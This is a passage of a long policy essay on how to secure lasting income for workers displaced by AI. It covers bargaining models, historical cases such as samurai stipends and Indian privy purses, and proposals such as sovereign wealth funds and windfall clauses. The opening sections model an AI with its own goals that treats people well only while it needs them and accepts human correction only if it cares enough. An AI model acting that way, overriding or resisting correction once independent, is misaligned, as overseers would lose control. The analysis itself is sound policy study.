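AI may never have goals of its own. For that case, Mohseni replaces the AI in the bargain with the people who control it, and the AI's care for humanity with their care for everyone else. The assessor would then depend on a few owners and officials, as Davidson expects. They may well be kinder than a machine with arbitrary goals, but the same condition on leverage applies.

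One example in the paper divides people into an elite, made up of 5% of the population, and everyone else. The elite controls something AI still needs, such as chips. Even if AI doesn't care about the elite at all, it gives them a good deal until it can do 92% as well without human help as with it. Everyone else needs AI to care about them much sooner. On a scale from 0 (no care) to 1 (caring about nothing else), AI's care for people would have to be 0.81 when it can do 50% as well without human help, and 0.96 when it can do 90% as well.

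The gap comes from assuming that ordinary people have less bargaining power than the elite and more to lose in a conflict. If the two were equally well placed, ordinary people would need no care at 50% independence. One reason to expect them to be worse placed is that they can replace each other. Mohseni shows that if several identical groups can supply what AI needs, they undercut one another until each gets only what it would have had without a deal. Assessors at one insurer have this problem if assessors at another will train the system instead.

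According to Mohseni, Matthew Barnett replies to such arguments that an AI that no longer needs people also has less reason to harm them. It takes few resources to satisfy people who want only to consume, so an AI with limited wants has little to gain by depriving them. The argument seems at least as strong for human owners. A billionaire who has everything he wants to buy would not notice the cost of the assessor's groceries, so even slight goodwill should be enough for him to pay for them.

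Mohseni agrees about people who want only consumption. But if they also want to be able to correct the AI, it has to give up something more valuable, and the more effective their corrections are, the more it has to care about people to accept them. By the same logic, owners might willingly pay to keep the assessor comfortable but resist a law that lets her and other voters raise the payment. The result would resemble the Gulf states, where citizens live well but don't decide how much they get.

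Owners' wants may not be limited either. Someone with all the houses he could use may still want more computing power than a rival. Barnett's reply is good if wealth stops being useful at some point, but much weaker if owners are competing for influence or market share.

### Reputation, repeated dealing and goodwill

Owners might keep a promise because they will need to make another one. If insurers cheat the assessors, nurses will refuse a similar offer from hospitals. This can work as long as there is another group whose consent the owners need. But if everyone knows that the nurses are the last such group, nothing stops the owners from cheating them. The nurses will therefore refuse even if the assessors were paid as promised, so the owners gain nothing by paying the assessors. In practice nobody knows which group will be last, so concern for their reputation may lead owners to keep their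 promises for quite a long time before they stop.

Repeated dealing usually helps keep promises because each side can punish the other for cheating. In the two-period example, the owners gain 70 a year by cheating, so to deter them workers would have to be able to destroy at least 70 of the 300 in annual output, or about 23%. They could do that if they still ran the ports. Fearon illustrates the limit with two gunslingers who would each rather live in peace than fight, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Expecting to meet many times doesn't deter either of them, because the one who is killed can't retaliate. Displaced workers who had lost all their leverage couldn't retaliate either, even if they lived comfortably.

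Acemoglu also finds that a ruler who expects to deal with his citizens for years may keep an agreement to tax them lightly, but only while there isn't too much for him to seize. If citizens invest so much that output becomes very large, seizing it all once may be worth more to him than years of the agreed taxes. The growth that makes support affordable could therefore also make breaking the agreement more tempting.

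That leaves goodwill. Mohseni calculates how much an AI with all the bargaining power would have to care about people, on the same scale from 0 to 1, once it no longer needs them and they can't impose any cost on it:

| AI's own productivity | Productivity of people's resources (*s*) | Care needed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 | 0.93 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.73 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 0.96 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.73 |

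Cheapness helps here, as the first two rows show, but the benefit disappears if the AI's own use for resources grows faster than people's needs shrink. Specific values such as 0.73 depend on the units the model uses to measure each side's gains, so only the direction is meaningful.

Competition could also drive out generosity, because versions of an AI that keep more resources spread faster in the model. Suppose inspectors catch 8% of the versions that leave people nothing and take half of their resources, for an average penalty of 4%. A version that leaves people 1% can survive, but one that leaves them 5% spreads more slowly than those that leave nothing. Generous companies might likewise grow more slowly, so goodwill probably needs some enforcement even when most owners are decent.

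Moderate goodwill from the AI can make agreement harder. In one of Mohseni's examples, people can halt AI before it becomes independent. When the AI doesn't care about them, they halt it in 65% of possible futures even though both sides could have gained by continuing. When its level of care is 0.8, that share rises to 86%, because people are already doing so well that they have more to lose. The share falls to zero only when the level of care reaches about 0.995. If the AI can commit in advance to giving people a later share, they halt it only when halting is the better choice, even if the AI has no goodwill. But they would need to agree on that commitment before losing their leverage, because afterward the stronger side would set the terms.

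### Why severance deals at each firm fall short

The assessor's best chance of a binding promise may be a severance contract with the insurer that employs her. A court can enforce it because the insurer doesn't control the state. If every firm negotiated a contract like this before automating, workers might not need a national promise.

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, explain why these deals wouldn't stop firms from automating too much. Displaced workers spend less, which hurts every firm that sells to them, but the firm that dismissed them bears only a fraction of that loss. Applying one set of the paper's illustrative assumptions to the assessor's $60,000 salary, with seven competing firms, gives these yearly figures:

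1. AI costs 30% of her salary, so the insurer saves $42,000.
2. She recovers 30% of her lost income elsewhere, which leaves her $42,000 short.
3. She used to spend half her income on the industry's products, so the industry loses $21,000 in sales.
4. Her insurer bears a seventh of that, $3,000, and its rivals lose $18,000.

The insurer therefore gains $39,000 before the cost of fitting AI into its work, but the industry gains only $21,000. Every firm faces the same choice, and together they can automate so much that their profits fall.

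Suppose the assessor negotiates severance worth $20,000 a year, which cuts the insurer's saving to $22,000. She spends half the severance on the industry's products, so lost sales fall to $11,000, but rivals still bear about $9,400 of that. To remove the loss, the insurer would have to pay her the full $42,000, and then it would save nothing by replacing her.

The rivals' owners bear the remaining loss, but they aren't part of her negotiation. The rivals' employees aren't either, because they still have their jobs and have nothing to negotiate with her insurer. The seven firms could agree to automate less, but each would gain by cheating, and none can easily check how much the others have automated. They also won't share profits voluntarily, because a firm gets back only about seven cents in extra sales for each dollar it gives its workers.

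Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas conclude that only a tax on each automated task would fully correct this, but their model leaves out a good deal. The basic version assumes that owners spend nothing in the industry. Hardly anyone spends half their income on insurance, for example, so the assumptions fit a whole economy better than a single industry. If owners spend much of their gains, the problem is smaller.

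Even without these assumptions, the insurer might be unable to keep its promise. An insurer that pays generous severance has higher costs than a rival that doesn't, and a new company that uses AI from the start has no assessors to compensate. If such competitors take its customers, the insurer may go bankrupt while it still owes her years of payments, and the court could then award her only a share of what is left. She would be safer with a smaller lump sum, paid before the system goes live.

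## Compare with past promises to groups that lost power

A government that promised the assessor an income would be less likely to go bankrupt than her insurer, but it could later break its promise. Governments have made similar promises to warriors, princes and Native American nations as those groups lost power. They have also made them to two groups of voters, Alaskans and American pensioners.

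### The samurai

Until 1868, Japan's samurai, about 5% of the population, served their lords as soldiers and officials in return for hereditary rice stipends. When a new central government abolished the lords' domains in 1871, it took over the stipends. *The Samurai Bond* (Basco and Tang, 2023) reports that they took up a quarter to a third of government spending in the 1870s. The government needed samurai less and less, because it began conscripting commoners into the army in 1873 and commoners could do most of the other work too.

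The stipends had already shrunk by then. Nakamura calculates in *National Unification and Land Reform in the Modernization Process of Japan (2)* that the shogun's own retainers, who were on the losing side in the civil war of 1868, had lost about 82% of theirs by January 1870. The lords did much better. They still had domains to hand over, and in exchange the government let each keep a tenth of his domain's revenue as personal income, which was often more than he had lived on before.

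The first buyout, in December 1873, was voluntary. The government offered samurai with small stipends six years' income, half in cash and half in bonds paying 8%, and extended the offer to those with larger stipends the next year. It also began taxing stipends, at up to 35% for the largest, which made keeping one less attractive. About a third of those eligible accepted. Many were so poor that they spent the money on living costs, and the government stopped the scheme in 1875.

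Some samurai were glad to give up their stipends. In *The Samurai Disestablished*, Sakeda and Akita describe Abei Iwane, a samurai from a defeated domain. His father had received 65 koku of rice a year (a koku is about 180 litres), but Abei was left with 16. He asked to give up his stipend, arguing that living on unearned income was bad for samurai and unfair to everyone else. His governor obstructed him for months, probably out of concern for samurai who would end up with nothing. Only 10 to 20% of the samurai in Abei's area wanted to give up their stipends.

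In August 1876 the government made conversion compulsory and paid entirely in bonds. Nakamura gives the terms for the three main groups:

| Former stipend, per year | People | Average bond | Interest as a share of the old stipend |
|---|---|---|---|
| ¥1,000 or more | 519 | ¥60,527 | 34–44% |
| ¥100 to ¥1,000 | 15,377 | ¥1,628 | 46–74% |
| Under ¥100 | 262,317 | ¥415 | 88–98% |

For the poorest group this was not obviously a bad price. Suppose a samurai swapped a permanent stipend of ¥32 a year for a bond worth 13 times as much, or ¥416, which paid 7% interest a year until the government redeemed it after 15 years. If he discounted future money at 10% a year, the stipend was worth ¥320 to him and the bond about ¥321. But earlier cuts had already reduced the stipend to ¥32. The average bond in this group paid 8 sen a day in interest (100 sen made a yen), while a labourer earned 24 sen.

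Another 35,000 people received bonds paying 10%, the highest rate offered. Nearly all of these bonds went to Kagoshima, home of the country's most formidable samurai. The government may have been buying off the people it feared most. But the 10% rate was for stipends that holders could already buy and sell, so this may be another case of people with property getting better terms than people with only customary claims.

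If the compensation was a bribe, it failed, because in 1877 samurai from Kagoshima led a revolt that took the government eight months to put down. The war cost around ¥50 million, and *The Inflation in the Early Meiji Era* (Shindo, 1954) shows that the government paid for it with paper money that nobody could exchange for silver. The government borrowed ¥15 million of this from a bank that the former lords had founded with their own compensation bonds.

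Prices then rose, with rice going from ¥5.16 a koku in 1877 to ¥10.49 in 1881, partly because of speculation. The interest on an average small bond, about ¥29 a year, bought 5.6 koku of rice before the inflation and 2.8 koku at its height. By 1884 rice was back to ¥5.37, so a samurai who had kept his bond would have regained nearly all of the lost buying power, but few could wait that long. Bond prices had also fallen, and in records covering about a third of the bonds, samurai still owned less than a fifth by 1882–83.

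The government redeemed every bond by 1906, so it kept its promise to whoever owned them by then. Most samurai had sold their bonds long before, often to merchants and moneylenders, and many had become wage earners or fallen into poverty.

### The Indian princes

At independence in 1947, hereditary princes ruled more than 500 states covering about two-fifths of India. Some had their own armies, and a few considered staying independent or joining Pakistan. To persuade them to join India, the new government promised many of them a tax-free annual payment called a *privy purse*. The 1950 constitution guaranteed these payments, and a constitutional guarantee is about the strongest legal form a government can give to a promise of money.

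By the late 1960s the princes had no armies or territory left to bargain with. In 1970 a constitutional amendment to abolish their privy purses failed by one vote in the upper house. The government then tried to end the purses by executive order, but the Supreme Court struck the order down. Indira Gandhi, the prime minister, called an early election and won by a large margin.

The new parliament gave itself clearer power to amend the constitution, then used that power against the princes. In the debate recorded in the Rajya Sabha's *Constitution (Twenty-sixth Amendment) Bill, 1971* (1971), a supporter of the bill reminded members that they had clarified this power only the session before. The Gazette of India's *Constitution (Twenty-sixth Amendment) Act, 1971* (1971) extinguished every right and obligation connected with the privy purses and offered the princes no compensation.

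The Parliament of India's *The Constitution (Twenty-sixth Amendment) Act, 1971* (1971) officially justified ending the princes' purses by calling them "unrelated to any current functions and social purposes". Japan's government had given much the same reason for ending samurai stipends in 1876, arguing that they had lost their basis once samurai no longer served a lord. A legislature could one day say the same about income paid to displaced workers. But the princes were mostly rich, and their purses were a hereditary privilege in a very poor country. An income that kept millions of former employees housed would be much harder to dismiss as outdated.

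### Treaty annuities

From the 1790s, the United States promised many Native American nations yearly payments of money or goods, usually in exchange for land. It made these promises in treaties, which are part of the country's supreme law under the Constitution. The nations also had leverage at first, because they occupied the land and could make settling it very difficult.

The oldest of these promises is still in force. A 1794 treaty granted the Six Nations, a confederacy in what is now New York, $4,500 a year forever. The government still delivers cloth under the treaty, but the sum has never risen and has lost nearly all its value to inflation.

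Other promises didn't last nearly as long. In 1851 American negotiators at Fort Laramie offered the nations of the northern Plains $50,000 a year for fifty years, partly so that migrants could cross their land safely. After the chiefs signed, the Senate cut the fifty years to ten, with five more if the president chose. The Dakota sold most of their land in Minnesota for annuities, also in 1851. The payment due in the summer of 1862 was late, many Dakota were hungry, and war broke out. Congress cancelled the remaining annuities in 1863 and used some of the money to compensate settlers.

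The Lakota, their western relatives, got better terms in 1868 because they had just fought the army to a standstill. The United States abandoned three forts, recognised the Black Hills as theirs, and promised not to take any of that land unless three-quarters of the adult men agreed. Miners found gold there in 1874. By then the buffalo herds were shrinking and the Lakota relied on government food, which gave the government power over them. In 1876 Congress announced that the food would stop unless they gave up the hills. Only about a tenth of the men signed, but Congress took the land in 1877.

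The Supreme Court ruled in 1903 that Congress could override a treaty with a Native American nation by passing a later law. Until Congress set up a special commission in 1946, nations generally needed an act of Congress to sue for compensation. The commission awarded about $818 million over the next three decades, usually based on what the land was worth when the government took it, without interest.

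The Black Hills award was larger because the Supreme Court decided in 1980 that Congress had taken property, which entitled the Lakota and other Sioux to interest. The hills had been worth $17.1 million in 1877, and 103 years of simple interest at 5% added about $88 million, for a total of roughly $105 million. The Sioux refused the money because they wanted the land back, and the untouched award has since grown to well over $1 billion. A court did eventually enforce the claim, but only after everyone who had lost the land had died.

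### Alaska's dividend

Alaskans still had their full voting power when their government cut their yearly oil dividend. The state constitution protects the oil fund's principal, but the dividend is set by an ordinary law. That law used a formula to set the amount from 1982, and the state paid it for 34 years in a row before the cut.

After oil prices collapsed, lawmakers could not agree in 2016 on how to close a deficit of several billion dollars, and Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of the money for dividends. Each resident received $1,022 instead of roughly $2,000. A state senator and two former legislators sued, arguing that the law required the state to release nearly $1.4 billion (Bohrer, 2017, *Alaska Supreme Court upholds Walker's veto of PFD funds*). Walker told the Associated Press (2017) that he had made the cut to protect future dividends.

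Alaska's constitution mostly bars the legislature from reserving revenue in advance for a particular purpose. The plaintiffs thought the amendment creating the fund had made an exception for its income. The state's Supreme Court disagreed, according to Justia's *Wielechowski v. Alaska* (2017), so legislators have to approve the dividend each year and the governor can veto it. In a passage quoted by iNFOnews, the court said the dividend "must compete for annual legislative funding just as other state programs".

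Voters seemed to object. In 2018 they elected as governor Mike Dunleavy, who had promised to pay the full amount set by the formula and make up for the earlier cuts. The legislature did neither. Voters also wanted schools and ferries, and Alaska has no income tax, so paying in full would have meant cutting those services, raising taxes or drawing down the fund. Between 2017 and 2025 the dividend ranged from $992 to $3,284, depending on what legislators agreed to each year.

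### American pensions

President Franklin Roosevelt wanted workers to pay into Social Security so that they would feel they had a legal, moral and political right to their pensions. The Supreme Court removed most of the legal right in *Flemming v. Nestor* in 1960, after the government stopped the pension of a man it had deported. He had been receiving $55.60 a month, according to the Cato Institute. A lower court had found that he had an "accrued property right" to the pension, as Justia records, but the Supreme Court said such rights would make it too hard to adapt the system to changing conditions. Pensioners kept some protection, because Congress may not take benefits away for a wholly arbitrary reason.

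Congress has used this freedom cautiously. When Social Security was running short of money in 1983, Congress raised the age for a full pension from 65 to 67, but phased it in so slowly that it affected nobody aged 46 or over. People already drawing a pension lost much less than younger workers did. Congress delayed one inflation increase by six months and began taxing the benefits of those with higher incomes.

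Social Security will face a harder test in the early 2030s, when, under current law, the fund that pays retirement benefits will run short and payments would fall by about a fifth unless Congress acts. Until then, benefits go out automatically and cutting them requires an act of Congress, whereas supporters of Alaska's dividend have to win a vote for it to be paid.

### A buyout paid at the start

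In 1747 the British Parliament abolished the private courts in which Scottish lords and clan chiefs had tried people on their lands. A rebellion had just failed, so the owners could not resist, and those who had joined it received no compensation. The others submitted claims, which judges in Edinburgh cut heavily. Parliament voted about £152,000 in 1748, including £21,000 for the Duke of Argyll. The owners had little say in the amount, but once they had the cash, no later Parliament could decide that they no longer deserved it. The slave owners and the first Irish landlords to sell had the same advantage.

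### Form, votes and wealth

| Promise | Legal form | Leverage when made, and later | Could recipients vote? | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samurai stipends | Custom, then government orders | Armed force, defeated in 1877 | No | Cut repeatedly, then converted to bonds |
| Samurai bonds | Government debt that holders could sell | Threat of revolt, then none | No | Redeemed by 1906, after most samurai had sold |
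| Privy purses | Constitution | Control of territory, then none | Yes, but they were very few | Abolished after almost 22 years |
| Treaty annuities | Treaty | Land and force, lost as settlers moved in | Mostly not until 1924 | Many cut short; some damages paid much later |
| Alaska dividend | Ordinary law | Votes throughout | Yes | Paid by formula for 34 years, then reduced |
| Social Security | Ordinary law | Votes throughout | Yes | Paid monthly since 1940, with gradual changes |
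| Scottish private courts | Cash | Little at any time | A few | Paid at the start |

A promise's legal rank seems to have mattered less than one might expect. India's constitutional guarantee and America's treaties failed, while ordinary laws have supported pensioners for more than eighty years.

Whether people received an asset or a yearly payment probably mattered more. The best evidence comes from comparing how the same government treated each. Alaska cut the dividend but left the fund's principal alone. India stopped the purses but let the princes keep much of their private property, and some of them turned their palaces into hotels. Owning an asset didn't help people who had to sell it in a bad year, as most samurai did. A bond may also be worth little. Japan's government repaid some of the domains' old debts to moneylenders in fifty-year, interest-free bonds, which traded at 16% of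 their face value in 1875.

Votes seem to have kept payments going without guaranteeing the amount. The payments survived in both cases where recipients made up a large part of the electorate, though Alaskans got less than they were promised under the formula. The princes could vote and even sit in parliament, but they were too few to affect the outcome.

Seven promises are too few to establish any of this firmly. Historians write more about dramatic betrayals than about payments that arrived on time for a century, so this list probably makes governments look less reliable than they are. The explanations also overlap. Pensioners have advantages besides their votes, and one case can't show which advantage matters most. The cases are more useful for ruling things out, since they show, for instance, that a constitutional guarantee isn't always enough and that people can keep the vote and still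 lose half of a payment.

Richer payers do not seem to have been more reliable. India abolished the privy purses even though they cost well under 1% of its central government's revenue. Alaska had more than $50 billion in its fund when it halved the dividend. The United States kept a promise it made in 1794 but broke a later one in 1877, when it was far richer. By 1980 it could easily afford to pay for the Black Hills, so wealth may at least make old claims easier to settle. Japan redeemed all of its bonds, although it was by far the poorest of these payers relative to what it owed. By then it wanted to borrow from the same kinds of people who owned the bonds, which gave it a practical reason to repay them.

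## Choose an arrangement that is hard to revoke

Anyone designing support for the assessor has to choose whether payments continue by default, like Social Security, or need a vote every year, like Alaska's dividend. They can also give her an asset instead of a yearly payment. To compare the options, it helps to ask when anything of value changes hands, who can reverse the arrangement, and what it pays if AI disappoints or if AI transforms the economy.

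Besides ordinary benefits and constitutional guarantees, there are four main options. A *sovereign wealth fund* owns assets on behalf of the state. *Universal basic capital* gives each person a stake in productive assets. A company that signs a *windfall clause* commits to give away part of its profits if they become extremely large. An *automatic trigger* starts payments when a statistic, such as the unemployment rate, crosses a threshold.

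| Arrangement | When value changes hands | Who can reverse it | If AI disappoints | If AI transforms the economy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statutory benefit | With each payment | A majority in the legislature | The full benefit, from ordinary taxes | The same sum, unless the law links it to growth |
| Constitutional guarantee | With each payment | A supermajority, or judges who read it narrowly | Usually subsistence | Usually subsistence |
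| Sovereign wealth fund | When the state acquires the assets | The legislature | Ordinary returns if diversified, little if it owns only AI companies | A great deal if it owns AI companies |
| Universal basic capital | When people receive their shares | The state by confiscation, or the owners by selling | As for a fund | As for a fund |
| Windfall clause | After the huge profits arrive | The company, if nobody can enforce the clause | Nothing | A large share of the highest profits |
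| Automatic trigger | When the statistic crosses the threshold | A majority in the legislature | Nothing | Whatever the law specifies |

### Benefits, guarantees and triggers

Only an ordinary benefit could support the assessor within months, because the government can pay it from existing taxes. But a majority can repeal it, and she would then own nothing.

A constitutional guarantee is harder to repeal but also harder to obtain. An amendment to the American constitution needs two-thirds of both houses of Congress and three-quarters of the states. The wording also matters. Alaska's constitution protects the fund's principal but not the payout formula. Protecting both could have prevented the cut to the dividend, although lawmakers would then have had to cut something else when oil prices collapsed.

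Triggers are meant to prevent delay while politicians argue about whether a crisis has started. The United States already has one, which extends unemployment benefits in a state when unemployment there passes set levels. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* recommends different responses for unemployment of about 5%, about 10% and an unprecedented level. American unemployment has not yet reached the lowest of these levels.

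Unemployment is a poor trigger on its own, because the official rate counts only people who are looking for work. If the assessor gives up looking, the rate falls slightly and her benefit becomes less likely to start. Anthropic suggests also watching other signals, such as wages and labour's share of income. In *AI Is Moving Fast*, Bores proposes three triggers for his AI Dividend: a sustained fall in the share of people in the labour market, falling pay in affected industries, or a rapid rise in AI-driven productivity without matching job growth. These would detect more of the harm, but they would also sometimes start payments when AI isn't the cause, since an ageing population also lowers participation.

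A trigger can start compensation on time when a statistic reaches a set threshold, but the legislature that wrote the trigger can raise the threshold as soon as the statistic gets close.

### Norway's fund

Norway's parliament created its oil fund in 1990, and the state made the first deposit in 1996. The state puts its oil and gas revenue into the fund, which invests only abroad, mostly in shares of thousands of companies. Each year parliament moves some of the money back into the national budget. Since 2001 a spending rule has limited these transfers, over time, to the return the government expects after inflation. The government first estimated that return at 4% and lowered its estimate to 3% in 2017.

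The fund now holds well over $2 trillion, or more than $390,000 for each citizen, according to Zuckerman in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* (2026). At 3%, that yields about $11,700 per citizen a year, so one country already has a fund large enough to pay everybody almost Bourne's $1,000 a month. Norway spends the money on public services and other parts of the budget instead of sending out cheques, so a displaced Norwegian would benefit mainly through the welfare state.

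The spending rule is a political agreement that parliament could drop by an ordinary majority, and governments exceed the usual amount in bad years, as in 2020. It has lasted mainly because the large parties support it and because anyone can check a proposed budget against a single percentage. The same rule might not last in a country whose parties distrust each other.

A fund designed like Norway's would cope well with an AI bust because it invests across many industries. Norway's fund lost about 14% in 2022 and kept operating. But Norway had oil revenue to invest, while the American government runs a large deficit. Zuckerman notes that economists on the left and right have warned that an American fund would have to borrow its starting money, unless companies hand over shares.

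### Taiwan's landlords and shares for everyone

In 1953 Taiwan's government made landlords sell most of their rented farmland to their tenants. The price was two and a half times the yearly harvest of the land's main crop. The government paid landlords 70% of it in bonds that paid out in rice or sweet potatoes over ten years, at 4% interest, and 30% in shares of four state companies. These companies made cement and paper, ran mines and factories, and processed farm products.

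Suppose a landlord's fields produced 10 tonnes of rice a year. The government had already capped rents at 37.5% of the main crop, so he was collecting 3.75 tonnes. He was paid the equivalent of 25 tonnes for the land, 17.5 in bonds and 7.5 in shares. The bonds paid him roughly 2.2 tonnes a year for ten years, and after that he had only the shares. This was much less than Irish landlords got in 1903, but because the bonds paid in crops, inflation couldn't wipe out their value as it did the samurai's income.

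The shares gave landlords a stake in the industries that were about to overtake farming. But the shares soon traded well below their face value, and many small landlords, who knew little about companies and needed money, sold them cheaply. Like the samurai bonds, the shares helped people who could afford to keep them. A few large families, such as the Koos of Taiwan Cement, became leading industrialists.

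Universal basic capital would make the same kind of payment to everybody. Its supporters argue, for example in Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A 'Social Contract' For The Intelligence Age*, that if machines earn the income, people need to own some of the machines. Shares in the assessor's own name are harder to take back than a benefit, because a government would have to seize them openly and pay her for them.

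The United States already has a very small version. According to The Standard's *Musk, Anthropic outline dueling approaches to AI-era philanthropy* (2026), the government puts $1,000 in an investment account, called a Trump Account, for each citizen born between 2025 and 2028. At 5% annual growth after inflation, that would be worth about $2,400 when the child turns 18. In October Elon Musk promised "every kid in America" one share of SpaceX, then worth about $146, according to The National's *Anthropic commits 5% stake to 'public benefit fund' amid growing AI backlash* (2026). The assessor, who is 48, would get neither because both are for children.

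A universal scheme also needs a rule for when people may sell their shares. If they can sell at once, many will do so in a bad year, but shares that can't be sold don't help someone who is about to lose her home. One compromise is to pay out the income and lock up the shares.

### The windfall clause

Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues at Oxford set out the best-known design in *The Windfall Clause* (2020). It works like an income tax with brackets, except that the company agrees to it voluntarily and the brackets depend on its profits as a share of world output. The dollar figures below assume world output of $120 trillion.

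| Part of the company's yearly profit | In dollars | Share given away |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% of world output | Up to $120 billion | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | $120 billion to $1.2 trillion | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | $1.2 trillion to $12 trillion | 20% |
| Above 10% | Above $12 trillion | 50% |

A company with a profit of $200 billion would owe $0.8 billion. At $2.4 trillion, it would owe about $251 billion, or roughly $30 for each person in the world. Companies might sign because the promise costs almost nothing in any future they consider likely, and they would get goodwill immediately.

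The promise is also suspect because signing it costs the company little. The company would owe large sums only after becoming one of the most powerful organisations on earth. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that American law probably allows directors to sign such a clause, but shareholders could still challenge it. Somebody would need a legal right to sue if the company didn't pay. The company could move its AI business into a new firm that never signed, or inflate its costs to reduce its stated profit. If the clause is a contract between the company and a charity, the two could agree to weaken it.

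OpenAI's history shows how such a commitment can change. In 2019 it capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment, with anything above that to go to its nonprofit parent. In 2025 it removed the cap and gave the nonprofit a stake of about 26% instead. The stake is probably worth more to the nonprofit if returns are ordinary, because the cap mattered only if they became enormous. But if they do become enormous, the nonprofit will get less than it would have under the cap.

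### What politicians and companies proposed in 2026

None of the new public funds or dividends proposed in 2026 appears to have become law by December. The proposals differ most in how soon anyone would have to contribute.

Senator Bernie Sanders wants AI companies to transfer shares to the government straight away. His *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, introduced in the U.S. Senate on 18 June, would apply to companies with more than $200 million a year in sales from AI models, data centres, chips or advanced robots. Each would issue new shares until the Treasury held half of the total. A company with 100 million shares would issue another 100 million, so someone who had owned 10% of it would own 5%. Companies with other businesses would have 90 days to split them off.

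Seven commissioners would vote the government's shares and choose directors, who could not be sued for putting public safety or workers' welfare ahead of profit. The president could remove a commissioner only for inefficiency, neglect or misconduct. The bill authorises Congress to spend 5% of the fund's average value each year but doesn't make the payment automatic, so recipients would depend on legislators to approve it, as Alaskans do now. The American Action Forum, a think tank critical of the plan, points out that the bill would override the votes that boards and shareholders normally hold before a company issues shares.

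Sanders has long campaigned against concentrated wealth, and he openly wants the power to slow AI down as well as a share of the profits. Roll Call (2026) judged the bill unlikely to pass while Republicans control Congress. If it doesn't pass, it will lapse when that Congress ends in early January 2027.

Bores wants the government to agree the terms now and collect later. Along with a tax on tokens, he proposes that it hold *warrants*, which are rights to buy shares at a fixed price. Suppose an AI company is worth $1 trillion and the government gets the right to buy 5% of it at a price that values it at $5 trillion. If the company reaches $3 trillion, the warrant is worthless. If it reaches $10 trillion, the government can pay $250 billion for shares worth $500 billion. The company gives up little unless it becomes far more valuable, and if it does, the government has a contract to enforce.

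Bores proposed this while running for Congress, when AI-funded political groups were spending heavily against him, according to Axios' *Alex Bores rolls out "AI dividend" plan to share AI wealth* (2026). A popular plan to share AI wealth was therefore useful to his campaign. He lost the June primary to Micah Lasher, who led by 39% to 35% with most votes counted, according to the Washington Examiner's *Micah Lasher wins Democratic primary to succeed Jerry Nadler* (2026). That means Bores won't be in the new Congress to introduce the plan.

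In April, OpenAI proposed a Public Wealth Fund that would give every citizen a stake in AI companies and in other businesses that use AI. It left open who would provide the money, and Thubron (2026), in *US government could take a stake in OpenAI*, quotes its suggestion that policymakers and AI companies work out together how to "seed" the fund. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) describes the ideas as "early and exploratory". In July, Abdullahi (2026), in *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says*, covered reports that the company was discussing giving the government a 5% stake. At the company's spring valuation of about $850 billion, that stake would be worth $42.5 billion. Paying out 4% of that each year would give each American about $5 a year.

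OpenAI had commercial reasons to make the offer. Salvaggio (2026) notes in *OpenAI's New 'Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age' is a Policymercial* that the company faced growing competition and was preparing to sell shares to the public. Zuckerman suspects that AI companies want the government as a shareholder because it would protect them from regulation and rivals.

President Trump said in June that he would discuss giving Americans "pieces" of AI companies. Stan (2026), in *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%*, found no legal mechanism for doing this. But Trump's government had already taken nearly 10% of the chipmaker Intel in exchange for subsidies, so a negotiated deal is possible. When Trump was asked again in October, he answered "I might", according to Cameron (2026) in *Silicon Valley Socialism*, who also cites a report that OpenAI's chief executive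 had privately denied planning to give up shares. A deal would let Trump offer voters a benefit without raising taxes and would give his administration influence over the companies.

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei prefers a different order, beginning with better data and incentives to keep people employed. If job losses were large and permanent, he would support a basic income, funded by taxes on relevant companies or on capital gains, and possibly capital accounts for everyone. Anthropic's framework would widen existing capital accounts in the mildest scenario but leaves wealth funds and equity-sharing until unemployment is unprecedented. Waiting avoids a drastic response to a problem that may never come. It also postpones the largest transfers until workers have lost most of their leverage, which suits the shareholders of AI companies, including Anthropic's.

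In October Anthropic also pledged 5% of its own shares to a public benefit fund, subject to shareholders' approval. The board may add 2% for every 50% rise in the company's value above a baseline. If the value tripled, the fund could own 9% or 13%, depending on how the company counts each 50% rise. A rising share resembles a windfall clause, except that the additions are optional and Anthropic would wholly own the fund, which is a company. AP's *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans* reports that Anthropic had not yet settled how the fund would be run. Anthropic made the pledge as it prepared to sell shares to the public and faced growing hostility to AI. The Standard valued the 5% at $75 billion to $100 billion, which is very large for a philanthropic gift.

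In *A Piece of the Machine*, the British Labour MP Liam Byrne (2026) suggested a National AI Dividend Fund. The state would take a share of the gains whenever public money, infrastructure or data helps to create private value. Byrne chairs a parliamentary committee, which can recommend a fund but can't create one. He wants British companies to adopt AI faster and fears that public distrust will stop them, so he sees the dividend partly as a way to win consent.

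Although Byrne doesn't stress this advantage, his plan would let the government ask for shares while companies still want something from it. He mentions that companies such as Microsoft have been offered connections to the electricity grid as late as 2033. An earlier date would be worth a lot to them, so the government could ask for shares in return. *Economic Governance of Autonomous Agents and Robots* (Syed, Akarma and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar but untested exchange, in which companies that receive large public grants, computing power or contracts hand over 1% to 5% of their equity.

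### How large a fund would have to be

*Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, bases its $7 trillion estimate on current valuations. A fund of that size paying out 4% a year would provide $280 billion, or about $820 for each of 341.8 million Americans. Paying each of them $12,000 would cost $4.1 trillion a year. The fund required would be that amount divided by the payout rate, or about $103 trillion at 4%.

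| Yearly payout | Payment per American from $7 trillion | Fund needed to pay $12,000 each |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | $610 | $137 trillion |
| 4% | $820 | $103 trillion |
| 5% | $1,020 | $82 trillion |

At 4%, the fund would have to be nearly fifteen times as large as the one Sanders proposes, more than three times American GDP, and probably worth more than all the companies on the American stock exchanges combined. The $7 trillion would take 28 years to reach that size if it grew by 10% a year after payouts, or about ten years if it grew by 30%. So even taking half of the AI industry would at first cover about 4% of the assessor's $20,000 floor, and taxes would have to cover the rest.

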